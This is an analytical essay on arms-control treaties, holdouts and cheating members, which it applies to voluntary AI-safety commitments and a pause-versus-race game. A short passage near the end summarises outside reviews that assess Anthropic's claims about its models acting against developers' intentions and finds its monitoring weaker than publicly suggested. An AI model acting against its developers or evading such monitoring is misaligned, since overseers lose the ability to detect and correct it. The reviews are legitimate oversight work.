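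Casualty counts are a poor guide to the damage that holdouts do. Recorded deaths and injuries fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to roughly 3,500 in 2013 and have nearly doubled since. Myanmar and Syria, both outside the treaty, accounted for just over half of the 2025 total. But many of the victims in Syria were people returning home after the fall of the Assad government, who found mines and unexploded shells left over from the war. Homemade mines, mostly made by armed groups that can't sign treaties, caused the largest share of casualties in 2024. A ban that binds states should have the most effect on factory-made antipersonnel mines, but casualties from those tripled between 2020 and 2024 to 1,540, the highest number since 2011.

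### Did armies simply lose interest?

The treaty can't have started the decline in trade, which began earlier. The United States banned exports in October 1992, and transfers had largely stopped by the middle of the decade. The campaign against mines also began in October 1992 and may deserve some of the credit, but the treaty at most kept the moratoria in place after public attention had moved on.

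Some armies had also decided that they could manage without mines. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's armed forces, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that other weapons could do the same job more efficiently. He added that antipersonnel mines don't work well against mechanised infantry and that somebody has to watch a minefield day and night. A general who believes this will get rid of old mines with or without a treaty. Countries outside the treaty destroy many mines when they routinely dispose of obsolete ammunition.

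But armies elsewhere are still interested in mines. Russia spent years developing a mine that senses footsteps, and used it in Ukraine. At the end of 2021 the Indian army received the first of 700,000 mines of a new domestic design. South Korea is developing an artillery-delivered mine that it may mass-produce from 2030. Demand seems to have fallen mainly in countries that have expensive alternatives to mines and no hostile army across the border.

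The best evidence that the ban itself restrained a holdout comes from the American supply of weapons to Ukraine. The treaty bans antipersonnel mines but not antitank mines. Announcing the first shipment of antipersonnel mines in November 2024, a State Department spokesperson said that the United States had already been sending antitank mines "for some time". The United States had held back antipersonnel mines for more than two and a half years of full-scale war. Lack of demand is unlikely to explain the delay, since Ukraine had asked for both kinds and armies lay them together. American officials might have hesitated even without a treaty, because antipersonnel mines are more dangerous to people on foot, but campaigners for the ban had spent thirty years spreading that kind of humanitarian concern.

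### The ban in a major war

The war in Ukraine has brought the most widespread use of antipersonnel mines in decades. Russian forces have laid at least 13 types, some of them made as recently as 2021. According to Global Rift, Ukraine's authorities say about 132,000 square kilometres, almost a quarter of the country, may contain mines or other unexploded weapons. The mined area is probably much smaller, but farmers can't use suspect land until someone has checked it. Russia has also opposed the treaty more openly. After years of abstaining on the UN General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the treaty, it cast the only vote against the resolution in 2024, while a record 173 countries voted in favour.

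The American transfers did a different kind of damage by undercutting the "virtual end to transfers" that Human Rights Watch (2024) listed among the treaty's achievements. The United States announced that it was sending antipersonnel mines to Ukraine on 20 November 2024, the same day the list was published. This went against both its 1992 moratorium and a policy the Biden administration had adopted in 2022. At least 29 countries and the European Union expressed concern, and the United States made a second announcement twelve days after the first.

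Ukraine willingly accepted the mines, although it belongs to the treaty. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy called them essential for stopping Russian assaults. Ukrainian volunteers have also raised money online to make 10,000 mines with 3D printers and drop them from drones, while the government maintains that Ukraine does not produce any.

When Ukraine tried to suspend the treaty in July 2025, it argued that Russia's invasion was a fundamental change of circumstances. It said that when it joined, it had relied on 1994 promises by Russia, Britain and the United States not to use force against it. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines replies that a promise never to use mines "under any circumstances" already covers war, whoever starts it. This reading of the treaty is convincing, but it doesn't help a commander who is short of soldiers and facing an army that uses mines freely. Competitive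 pressure is strongest in that position, and here it came from a holdout that was also the invader.

### Why five neighbours left

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They said military threats to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had significantly increased and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland followed in April. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February.

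All five blamed Russia, mostly because it was dangerous and only partly because it was outside the treaty. Russia was already a holdout when Lithuania joined in 2003, Estonia in 2004, Latvia in 2005, and Finland and Poland in 2012, and none of them treated that as a reason to stay out. Belarus, the other country the ministers named, is a member of the treaty. If Russia had also been a member and had still invaded Ukraine, its neighbours would probably have wanted to be free of the treaty.

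Finland made the most explicit link between leaving the treaty and Russia's refusal to join it. President Alexander Stubb complained that Russia was not in the treaty and used mines ruthlessly. But when Prime Minister Petteri Orpo announced the plan to leave, he said that Finland faced no immediate military threat and wanted to prepare for changes in its security. Less than six months earlier, Finland had joined the other Nordic countries in a statement reaffirming their commitment to the treaty.

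The armies had not been demanding mines either. Finland's defence forces wrote in 2022 that they did not see antipersonnel mines as a critical capability. Latvia's armed forces advised against withdrawing from the Mine Ban Treaty in January 2024. In December 2024 the Estonian commander, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee that the country could defend itself without leaving. Russia had been mining Ukraine for almost three years by then, so its use of mines can't by itself explain why ministers took the opposite view three months later.

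In between, a new American administration had raised doubts about whether the United States would defend Europe, and a country that may have to hold its border alone for longer has more use for cheap obstacles. The American mine shipments may also have made leaving less embarrassing. The four ministers acted together, so no country had to leave first.

The treaty's defenders emphasized the armies' earlier assessments and also made a humanitarian argument. Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, called the idea of a "safe" mine a fallacy. The African Group at the UN, whose members include some of the most heavily mined countries, said that withdrawals would erode hard-won gains and confidence in the treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched a campaign to uphold the existing bans, and more than 80,000 people across Europe signed a petition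 asking the five governments to stay.

The military part of that reply is weaker than it was in early 2024. Russian minefields helped stop Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive, even though Ukraine used modern armoured vehicles. Much of this effect came from antitank mines, which the treaty allows, but antipersonnel mines made them slower and more dangerous to clear. A government could reasonably weigh this differently from Kalniņš.

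The other members put little pressure on the five countries that were leaving. At least 22 of the treaty's then 166 members spoke out, and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines calls the public reaction "relatively muted". A ban that depends on disapproval is weak if most of its members won't express any. NATO governments had a particular reason to stay quiet, since they were asking the same five countries to guard the alliance's border.

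The departures have not set off a general exit. MAG, a charity that clears mines, reports in *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) that Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have all joined recently. Lebanon joined even though both of its neighbours, Israel and Syria, are outside the treaty and it has fought Israel within the past few years.

The five countries that left the landmine ban matter more to it than five members like Tonga. Tonga has no land border and no stock of mines, so it gives up nothing by keeping the promise. Finland had destroyed about a million mines to comply. Finland, Lithuania and Poland now plan to make new ones, and Estonia and Latvia intend to buy them.

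### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters many small explosives over a wide area. Some fail to go off and lie on the ground like mines. Norway led the negotiations for the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which followed the same kind of process as the mine treaty. The convention has about 110 members, but the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and Ukraine never joined.

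The Convention on Cluster Munitions lets members take part in military operations alongside countries that use cluster munitions, provided they don't use the weapons themselves. This concession to America's allies probably helped NATO countries to join, but it did not bring in the United States. Softening a treaty to accommodate a holdout therefore doesn't necessarily persuade that country to join.

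The convention restrained holdouts in the war less than the mine treaty did. Russia used cluster munitions from the first days of the invasion, and Ukraine has used them too. The United States began supplying them to Ukraine in July 2023, sixteen months before it sent any antipersonnel mines. MAG (2026) lists nine countries where new use in 2025 and 2026 has probably or possibly left fresh contamination. Three of them, Afghanistan, Lebanon and Mali, belong to the convention, so membership has not protected their land.

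Lithuania became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Its parliament voted to withdraw in July 2024, citing the threat from Russia, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. Lithuania had never owned cluster munitions, so joining had not required it to give any up, but it now wanted to be free to acquire them. Its closest allies in the region, Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland, had never joined.

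Twelve days after Lithuania's exit took effect, the defence ministers of the Baltic states and Poland recommended leaving the mine treaty. Opponents of Lithuania's decision had warned that it would set a precedent, and the timing seems to support them. But fear of Russia drove both decisions, and the four countries might have left the mine treaty even if Lithuania had kept its earlier promise.

### A nuclear ban without nuclear powers

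The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is the extreme case of this approach. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt it, many of them frustrated by how little the recognised nuclear powers had done to disarm under the NPT. It has been in force since January 2021 and forbids its members to develop, own, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. None of the nine countries that have nuclear weapons has joined, nor has any member of NATO. The United States, Britain and France said the day it was adopted that they did not intend ever to join.

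This treaty helps test Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point. More than 70 countries have joined, over a third of all states, but no cascade has reached the critical ones. The mine treaty had a similar share of supporters in May 1997, but its eventual members included 36 countries that had once made mines. Having many members appears to do little if none of them has to give anything up.

The main purpose of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons depends almost entirely on the nine nuclear powers, because without them it can't remove a single warhead. Nearly all of its members had already promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. For now, the ban can contribute by making these weapons seem less legitimate.

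Supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons see a sign of its influence in a declaration that G20 leaders adopted in November 2022. It called the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible", a few months after the treaty's members had condemned all nuclear threats in similar terms. Six G20 members have nuclear weapons. But the wording may have had other causes, because Russia had been making nuclear threats over Ukraine, and China and India had their own reasons to discourage them. Since then the nuclear powers have continued to modernise their arsenals, and several have enlarged them. They regard nuclear weapons as a guarantee of survival, and no other weapon can replace them in that role.

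### When stigma reaches a holdout

Few governments outside the mine treaty defend mines as such. Explaining their votes at the UN in 2024, Cuba, Egypt, India, Iran, Pakistan and South Korea all supported the treaty's humanitarian aims but said that their security needs prevented them from joining. Bower's argument predicts such statements, but they are also easy to make, and India was developing new mines when it made one. Egypt and Iran also complained that the treaty was negotiated outside the UN. Avoiding the veto made a strict ban possible, but it gave these governments a respectable reason to treat the ban as other countries' rule.

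Stigma has changed what holdouts do mainly where they could manage without the weapon. The American policy of 2022 gave up antipersonnel mines everywhere except the Korean Peninsula, where the army thought it needed them. The United States had asked for roughly the same exception in Oslo 25 years earlier. Even the change elsewhere depended on who was president. The campaign against landmines took the United States off its list of producers in 2014, put it back in 2020 when Donald Trump's administration reversed the policy, and removed it again in 2022. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, the United States never internalized the norm.

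It also helps if the holdout depends on someone who cares about the ban. Singapore rejects the mine treaty and has told the UN that a blanket ban might be counterproductive. But its only known producer, Singapore Technologies Engineering, announced in 2015 that it no longer designed, made or sold antipersonnel mines. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, gave them up a year later, citing falling orders and a political climate that made it hard to get approval for foreign sales. Both are large companies that sell many other products, and the goodwill of investors and customers was probably worth more to them than a controversial weapon.

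Armed groups that want recognition can respond similarly. They cannot join the treaty, but since 1997 at least 70 have promised to stop using mines. No group made a new promise between January 2024 and October 2025.

An isolated government has much less to lose by using mines. Myanmar's army has used them every year since the campaign began reporting in 1999, and North Korea has been laying new ones along its borders with South Korea and China. Russia already faces sanctions and condemnation for invading Ukraine, so disapproval of its mines adds little pressure.

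The prospect of war can override the stigma in less isolated countries too. After gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, India and Pakistan massed troops along their border and laid mines there in one of the largest such operations in decades. Both countries had moratoria on exporting mines but still used their own. When the crisis passed, both armies began to clear the minefields.

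## Is an open holdout worse than a member that cheats?

Four states remain outside the Chemical Weapons Convention: Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. Since the treaty took effect in 1997, the only well-documented chemical attack by any of them is the 2017 murder of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, with the nerve agent VX at a Malaysian airport. Syria, a member since 2013, has used chemical weapons on its own towns many times. Britain concluded that Russia, also a member, used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018.

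This record makes cheats look worse than holdouts partly because nearly every government able to use such weapons is a member. Syria's deadliest attack also came before it joined. A fairer comparison is between how the same state would act outside a commitment and as a dishonest member.

### Trust and exposure

Other states are less prepared for a member that cheats than for an open holdout, and the cheat may also learn what they know by attending their meetings. But it has to hide its work, which usually makes the work slower and smaller. If the commitment provides for inspections, the cheat has also agreed to admit inspectors who may catch it.

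In the invented weapons ban used earlier to define strategic weight, one holdout caused 300 deaths a year. Suppose it would cause 500 if the members had no gas masks, vaccines or warning systems, and that they give these up if the holdout joins. If it joins and secretly keeps its whole programme, 500 people die each year, 200 more than when it stayed out. If secrecy forces it to halve the programme, 250 die, slightly fewer than when it stayed out. The death toll is the same in both cases if it secretly keeps 60% of the programme.

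Suppose the cheat keeps everything and the others find out after four years. If they rebuild their defences but can't make it stop, deaths average 380 a year over ten years, still worse than if it had never joined. If they do make it stop, the average is 200. Finding out only puts the members where an open refusal would have put them from the start, so the outcome depends heavily on how they respond.

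### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed at once and then expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian drug business. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

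In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected otherwise and asked for an explanation, but they had no right to visit. Some Western scientists found the meat story plausible. Firm evidence came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and ordered an end to it. Russia agreed to let American and British teams visit, but the visits stopped within a few years, before the teams had seen any of its military laboratories.

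Membership did not shrink the Soviet programme, which was probably the largest biological weapons programme in history. It is less clear how much the false promise harmed other countries. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so its decision to disarm didn't depend on trusting the Soviet signature. The greater danger was to public health. Most countries had stopped vaccinating against smallpox by about 1980, after the disease had disappeared, while Soviet plants were making the virus by the tonne, according to Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992. If the Soviet Union had openly kept the right to such weapons, other governments might have been slower to give up the vaccine. But they might still not have known about the smallpox work, since a state outside a treaty can also keep its weapons secret.

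Britain and the United States could confront Soviet and then Russian leaders about the broken promise, which they could not have done with a state that had promised nothing. But it took nearly twenty years, several defectors and the collapse of the Soviet Union to get an admission. The lack of inspections also harmed Soviet trust in the United States. Soviet scientists heard from their superiors that the Americans were cheating, and the treaty gave the United States no way to prove otherwise.

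### Syria before and after it joined

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, hit the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus and killed hundreds of people. The American government put the toll at more than 1,400. Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, although it had accepted the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of poison gas in war. The United States threatened air strikes, and within weeks Russia and the United States had arranged for Syria to join the convention. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by mid-2014 ships had taken them all out of the country.

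In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible, as they had for several chlorine attacks. Chlorine is legal to own because waterworks and factories need it, so Syria never had to hand it over.

Syria's membership still changed a good deal. Syria could no longer use the 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it had surrendered, and none of its later attacks killed nearly as many people as the one on Ghouta. Fear of American air strikes may partly explain the lower death tolls. When Syria disarmed, the inspectors also obtained samples of its sarin ingredients, and impurities in those samples later matched chemicals from Khan Shaykhun. If Syria had never joined, the investigators would not have had those samples for comparison.

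The other members knew Syria was responsible but could not make it stop. Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint investigation in November 2017, and the treaty's members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021. Inspectors began to get real cooperation only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. Syria was still probably less dangerous as a cheat than as a holdout, because it kept only part of its arsenal and few governments had ever trusted it enough to relax their precautions.

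### Iraq and Libya

Iraq and Libya tried to build a nuclear bomb while members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre, Tuwaitha, about twice a year to check the material Iraq had declared. Iraqi scientists did some of the secret work in other buildings at the same site.

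The inspectors discovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the Security Council gave them much wider powers. Iraq might have had a bomb within a few years. Its membership had made it look more trustworthy than it was, but the inspections did have some effect. Iraq left its declared reactor fuel alone until after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, probably because inspectors might have noticed that fuel was missing. It then started a crash effort to turn the fuel into a weapon.

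War ended Iraq's programme, but the discovery of that programme led to better inspections elsewhere. An additional agreement drawn up in 1997 lets inspectors visit undeclared sites and take environmental samples in countries that accept it. Once a country has been caught cheating, others may also not believe it later. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because they thought it was rebuilding its forbidden weapons, but they found no active programme.

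Libya ordered parts for about 10,000 centrifuges from A. Q. Khan's network. The inspectors missed this as well, but British and American intelligence uncovered it. When Libya gave up its programme, its membership made the next steps easier because the inspectors already had a legal right to work there. Within weeks, American aircraft were carrying away the most sensitive equipment.

Neither country got a bomb, whereas India, Pakistan and Israel built one outside the treaty. Those three may have been more determined and capable. But a nuclear programme needs large plants and unusual materials, which makes a secret one slow and vulnerable. A biological weapons programme can look like a vaccine factory, and the Soviet Union hid its programme for nearly two decades. A promise to test AI models carefully is closer to the biological case, because an outsider can see that a company has released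 a model but not whether the company skipped a test.

### Have AI companies kept their promises?

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included having people attack the companies' models to find dangers, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights (the trained parameters) from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what all 16 had done by the end of 2024.

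They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff. A company got a point only if its own published documents showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers scored each of the 480 answers independently and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%). Apple scored lowest, with four (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the group that joined two months later averaged 45%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and none got full marks.

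A company that scored zero in Wang and colleagues' study didn't necessarily break its word. The companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence, and a careful company might keep quiet about its security to avoid helping thieves. The scoring was also generous in places. Companies did best on labelling AI-made images and audio, but half of them made no such content and got most of those points automatically. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that worked against it.

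The study covers only companies that signed, so it can't show whether signing changed what they did. The early signatories may have scored higher because they were already more careful.

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check. An early edition of METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR still counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline.

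A company can have a framework and still not do everything it promised. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, judged that most of the original signatories had not fully met the Seoul commitments. Its examples included Meta and xAI, which are both on METR's list of companies with frameworks.

A company can also rewrite a promise that becomes inconvenient. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) recounts how Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained to Anthropic's Dario Amodei about the latest version of the company's safety policy. Calvin said it drops the commitment to slow down or stop, whatever rivals do, if Anthropic can't give enough assurance that its models are safe. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A state that wants to change a treaty usually needs the other members to agree, but a company can revise its own policy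 and remain a signatory in good standing, even though it is now as free as a holdout on the part it dropped.

### What outsiders can learn about a member

Anthropic has let outsiders look more closely than most companies have. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) examined the company's claim that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the models it had in July, but mainly because those models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and training, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

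The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples in the report that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

METR had much fuller access for its next two publications. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative,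 saying it could help other developers move faster.

That is a reasonable worry, and nuclear inspectors keep commercial secrets for similar reasons. But the public has to trust the evaluator because it can't check the reasoning. METR's terms make that trust a little easier because they let METR disclose that a company has removed material and whether the removal affected METR's findings.

These reviews depend on Anthropic's consent, and a company outside every commitment could invite METR in just as easily. Joining a commitment helps if it obliges the company to give evaluators access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions METR's new access alongside the pledge on outside evaluators that the company made in a White House agreement.

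### A weak promise from everyone or a strict one from most

That agreement, the White House Accord of September 2026, has six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They promised to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, hire outside auditors and have an independent committee of the board review progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way to enforce the promises. President Donald Trump called them "morally binding", and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described them as a start.

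In October the government's AI task force told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force did not attach a penalty to the Accord. The Accord's original text had no deadlines either, so a company that had done nothing could always say it was still preparing.

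The companies agreed to some dates on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same day, it "will aim" to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

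The deadlines make it possible to catch a member breaking a promise. On 1 January anyone will be able to ask each company for the name of its auditor. The promise about the board is much harder to break, because the companies will only "aim" to hold the meeting, according to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. As Stan points out, no date has been set for the auditors to finish. None of the deadlines requires a company to hold back a model that an auditor considers dangerous.

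Negotiators could have asked for much more and accepted that some companies would refuse. The earlier example of six AI developers gives a rough idea of when that would be better. In that example, a strict commitment cuts a careless developer's yearly risk of causing a disaster from 5% to 1%, but one developer stays out. Suppose all six would accept a weaker promise that takes each only part of the way to 1%. The table shows what share of the strict commitment's reduction the weaker promise would have to achieve to do equally well.

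| Strict commitment with one holdout | Total yearly risk | Share the weak promise must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout at 5%, all five members comply | 9.7% | 83% |
| Holdout at 5%, two of the five members cheat | 16.8% | 49% |
| Holdout at 20%, all five members comply | 23.9% | 48% |

If the holdout is no more dangerous than the other developers and the members keep their word, the weak promise would have to bring every developer's risk down to about 1.7% to beat the strict commitment. If the holdout is especially dangerous or the strict terms tempt members to cheat, the weak promise needs to reduce risk by only about half as much. If the developers' risks are fully correlated, so that the most careless developer determines the overall risk, any promise that makes all six even slightly safer beats a strict one with a careless holdout.

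The Accord probably falls well short of half. Audits reduce risk only if someone acts on the findings, and the companies have not said what they would do after a bad one. The comparison also assumes that members keep the weak promise, but Wang and colleagues found public evidence for only about half of what companies promised the White House in 2023. A strict commitment that most developers kept would then be worth more, even with a holdout or two.

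A weak promise could also do harm if it took the place of a law. Duball describes the Accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks. OpenAI already faces a class-action lawsuit in California over a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the lawsuit does not depend on OpenAI's membership in the Accord.

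The best argument for starting with weak terms is that members can tighten them later. The ozone treaty of 1987 originally required rich countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Three years later the members agreed to phase them out. The Biological Weapons Convention also began with weak terms, but it still has no inspection system. Its members spent years negotiating one, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Regular scientific reviews, cheap substitutes and a trade ban helped the ozone negotiators. The Accord's signatories quickly added dates, within three months of signing, but they have so far left open what happens to a company that misses one.

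## What happens when a promise binds only if every rival makes it too?

In the example of six AI developers, one careless holdout cancelled about 18% of the benefit of a full agreement, because the other five stayed careful without it. A clause releasing everyone if any developer stayed out would have let the holdout cancel all of the benefit, raising the total yearly risk from 9.7% to 26.5%, the same as with no agreement. The clause would have given the holdout a veto without making the holdout itself any more dangerous.

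A conditional promise binds only if named others, or all others, accept or keep it too. Governments have made such promises for more than a century, with mixed results, and the leading AI companies now talk about slowing down on similar terms.

### The clause that released everyone

The Hague Convention of 1907 on land warfare banned poison, pillage and the killing of soldiers who had surrendered. It applied "only if all the belligerents are parties to the Convention", which lawyers call a general participation clause. The Convention's drafters expected wars between alliances, and commanders did not want to follow rules that an enemy's ally could ignore.

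Serbia and Montenegro never ratified the 1907 convention. The First World War began with Austria-Hungary's attack on Serbia, so on a strict reading the convention's rules never applied during the war, even between great powers that had ratified them. This had less effect in practice, because an 1899 convention that both Serbia and Montenegro had ratified contained most of the same rules. Each side continued to accuse the other of breaking the law.

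Negotiators dropped the clause in 1929. The Geneva Conventions of that year, on prisoners of war and the wounded, required members to keep the rules towards one another even if a non-member was fighting too. The Soviet Union stayed out of the convention on prisoners, and under the old wording that would have released Germany from its duties to British and American prisoners as well during the Second World War. The great majority of those prisoners survived German captivity, while around three million Soviet prisoners died. Nazi racial policy explains the difference much better than treaty law does, though German leaders used the Soviet Union's failure to ratify as an excuse.

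At Nuremberg, defence lawyers argued that the old clause made the 1907 convention inapplicable because several countries in the war had never joined it. The judges replied that by 1939 all civilised nations recognised its rules as custom, which binds a state whether or not it has signed. The 1949 Geneva Conventions went further than those of 1929 by requiring members to also follow the rules towards a non-member that accepts and applies them. A holdout can therefore gain protection by following the rules, and its refusal to join doesn't remove anyone else's protection.

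### Battleships that grew by degrees

The London Naval Treaty of 1936 was a compromise between giving holdouts a veto and making an unconditional promise. Japan left the conference in January because the others would not grant it a fleet as large as theirs. Britain, France and the United States went ahead and limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns. But the gun limit would rise to 16 inches if any power in the earlier Washington naval treaty had not accepted it by April 1937, and it did rise because Japan refused.

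Another clause allowed members to exceed the tonnage limit if a non-member built a bigger ship. In early 1938, after rumours that Japan was building one, the three governments asked it for an assurance that it was not. Japan refused, and in June they raised the limit to 45,000 tons. They acted on a suspicion that turned out to be correct. In November 1937 Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, which would carry 18.1-inch guns and displace more than 60,000 tons.

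Japan's refusal therefore loosened the rules but did not end them. Members could build battleships about 29% heavier, but they kept the limits on cruisers and went on exchanging their building plans until the war began in 1939. The treaty did not restrain Japan. A promise that loosens automatically can also disadvantage whoever acts on the strict version first. Britain needed ships quickly and ordered 14-inch guns for its new battleships before the deadline, while the United States waited and put 16-inch guns on its own.

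### A test ban with 44 vetoes

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only when 44 listed states have all ratified it. The negotiators chose states that had nuclear power or research reactors. Any one of the 44 can block the treaty, whereas the ozone treaty required a minimum number of countries and share of consumption without naming particular countries. Nearly 180 states have ratified the test ban, but it can't enter into force without the nine listed states that are still missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but have not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

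The list was partly meant to bind India, Pakistan and Israel, because Britain, China and Russia did not want a ban that left those three free to test. India called it coercion and blocked the text in the negotiating body, so supporters took it to the UN General Assembly. Some of the nine also appear to be waiting for one another. Pakistan has long linked its position to India's, and many diplomats expect China to ratify only after the United States, whose Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Russia said it withdrew its ratification because the United States had not ratified.

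Even so, nearly all states have stopped testing. Governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1996. Since 1998, only North Korea is known to have tested, six times, most recently in 2017. The other countries that have tested observe voluntary halts, which is easier for the most experienced of them because computer simulations have made testing less necessary. The treaty's network of seismic and other sensors is already working and detected all six North Korean explosions.

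The nine holdouts have kept the treaty from taking legal effect, but this has removed only a small part of its practical benefit. Members cannot demand an on-site inspection until the treaty takes effect. American officials have accused Russia and China of very small secret tests, which both deny, and nobody can send inspectors to settle the dispute. A voluntary halt is also easy to end. President Donald Trump announced in October 2025 that the United States would start testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, although his energy secretary then said that this would not involve nuclear explosions.

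### When does it pay to pause?

Game theorists distinguish two situations in which a group might fail to cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone cooperated. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each player prefers to cooperate if the others will, and defects only out of fear that they won't.

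Suppose a developer has to choose between pausing and racing, with these payoffs:

| The developer's choice | Every rival pauses | At least one rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

This is an assurance game, because pausing is the better reply if everyone else pauses (4 against 3). Let q be the chance that every rival pauses. The expected payoffs are:

pausing: 4q + 0 × (1 − q) = 4q

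racing: 3q + 2 × (1 − q) = 2 + q

Pausing is worth it only if 4q is at least 2 + q, so q, the chance that every rival pauses, must be at least 2/3. A single rival must therefore be at least 67% likely to pause. With five rivals who decide independently and are equally likely to pause, each must be about 92% likely to do so, because the chance that all five pause is the fifth power of each one's chance. If each is 90% likely to pause, the chance that all five do is only 59%, so the developer races, even though all six developers may want the pause. One rival with a 50% chance of pausing is enough to make the developer race even if the other four are certain to pause, since racing is then worth 2.5 and pausing 2.

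If the payoff for racing while others pause rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The expected payoff from racing is then 2 + 3q, which exceeds the 4q from pausing however confident the developer is that its rivals will pause. Reassurance therefore can't persuade it to pause. That would take a penalty for racing or a contract that prevents it.

Good monitoring helps in the assurance game because it shortens the time a developer spends pausing alone. If the developer can spot a cheat early and resume work, its payoff when a rival cheats might be 1.5 instead of 0. The required probability that all rivals pause, q, then falls from 2/3 to 1/3, so each of five rivals needs to be only about 80% likely to pause. Pausing can now be worthwhile even if one rival is only 50% likely to pause, provided the other four are each at least 90% likely to.

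The assumption of independence is probably too pessimistic. If each developer watches the same few rivals, one credible announcement could move all of them together, though shared doubts spread in the same way. In the extreme case where all five always decide alike, 67% for the group is enough.

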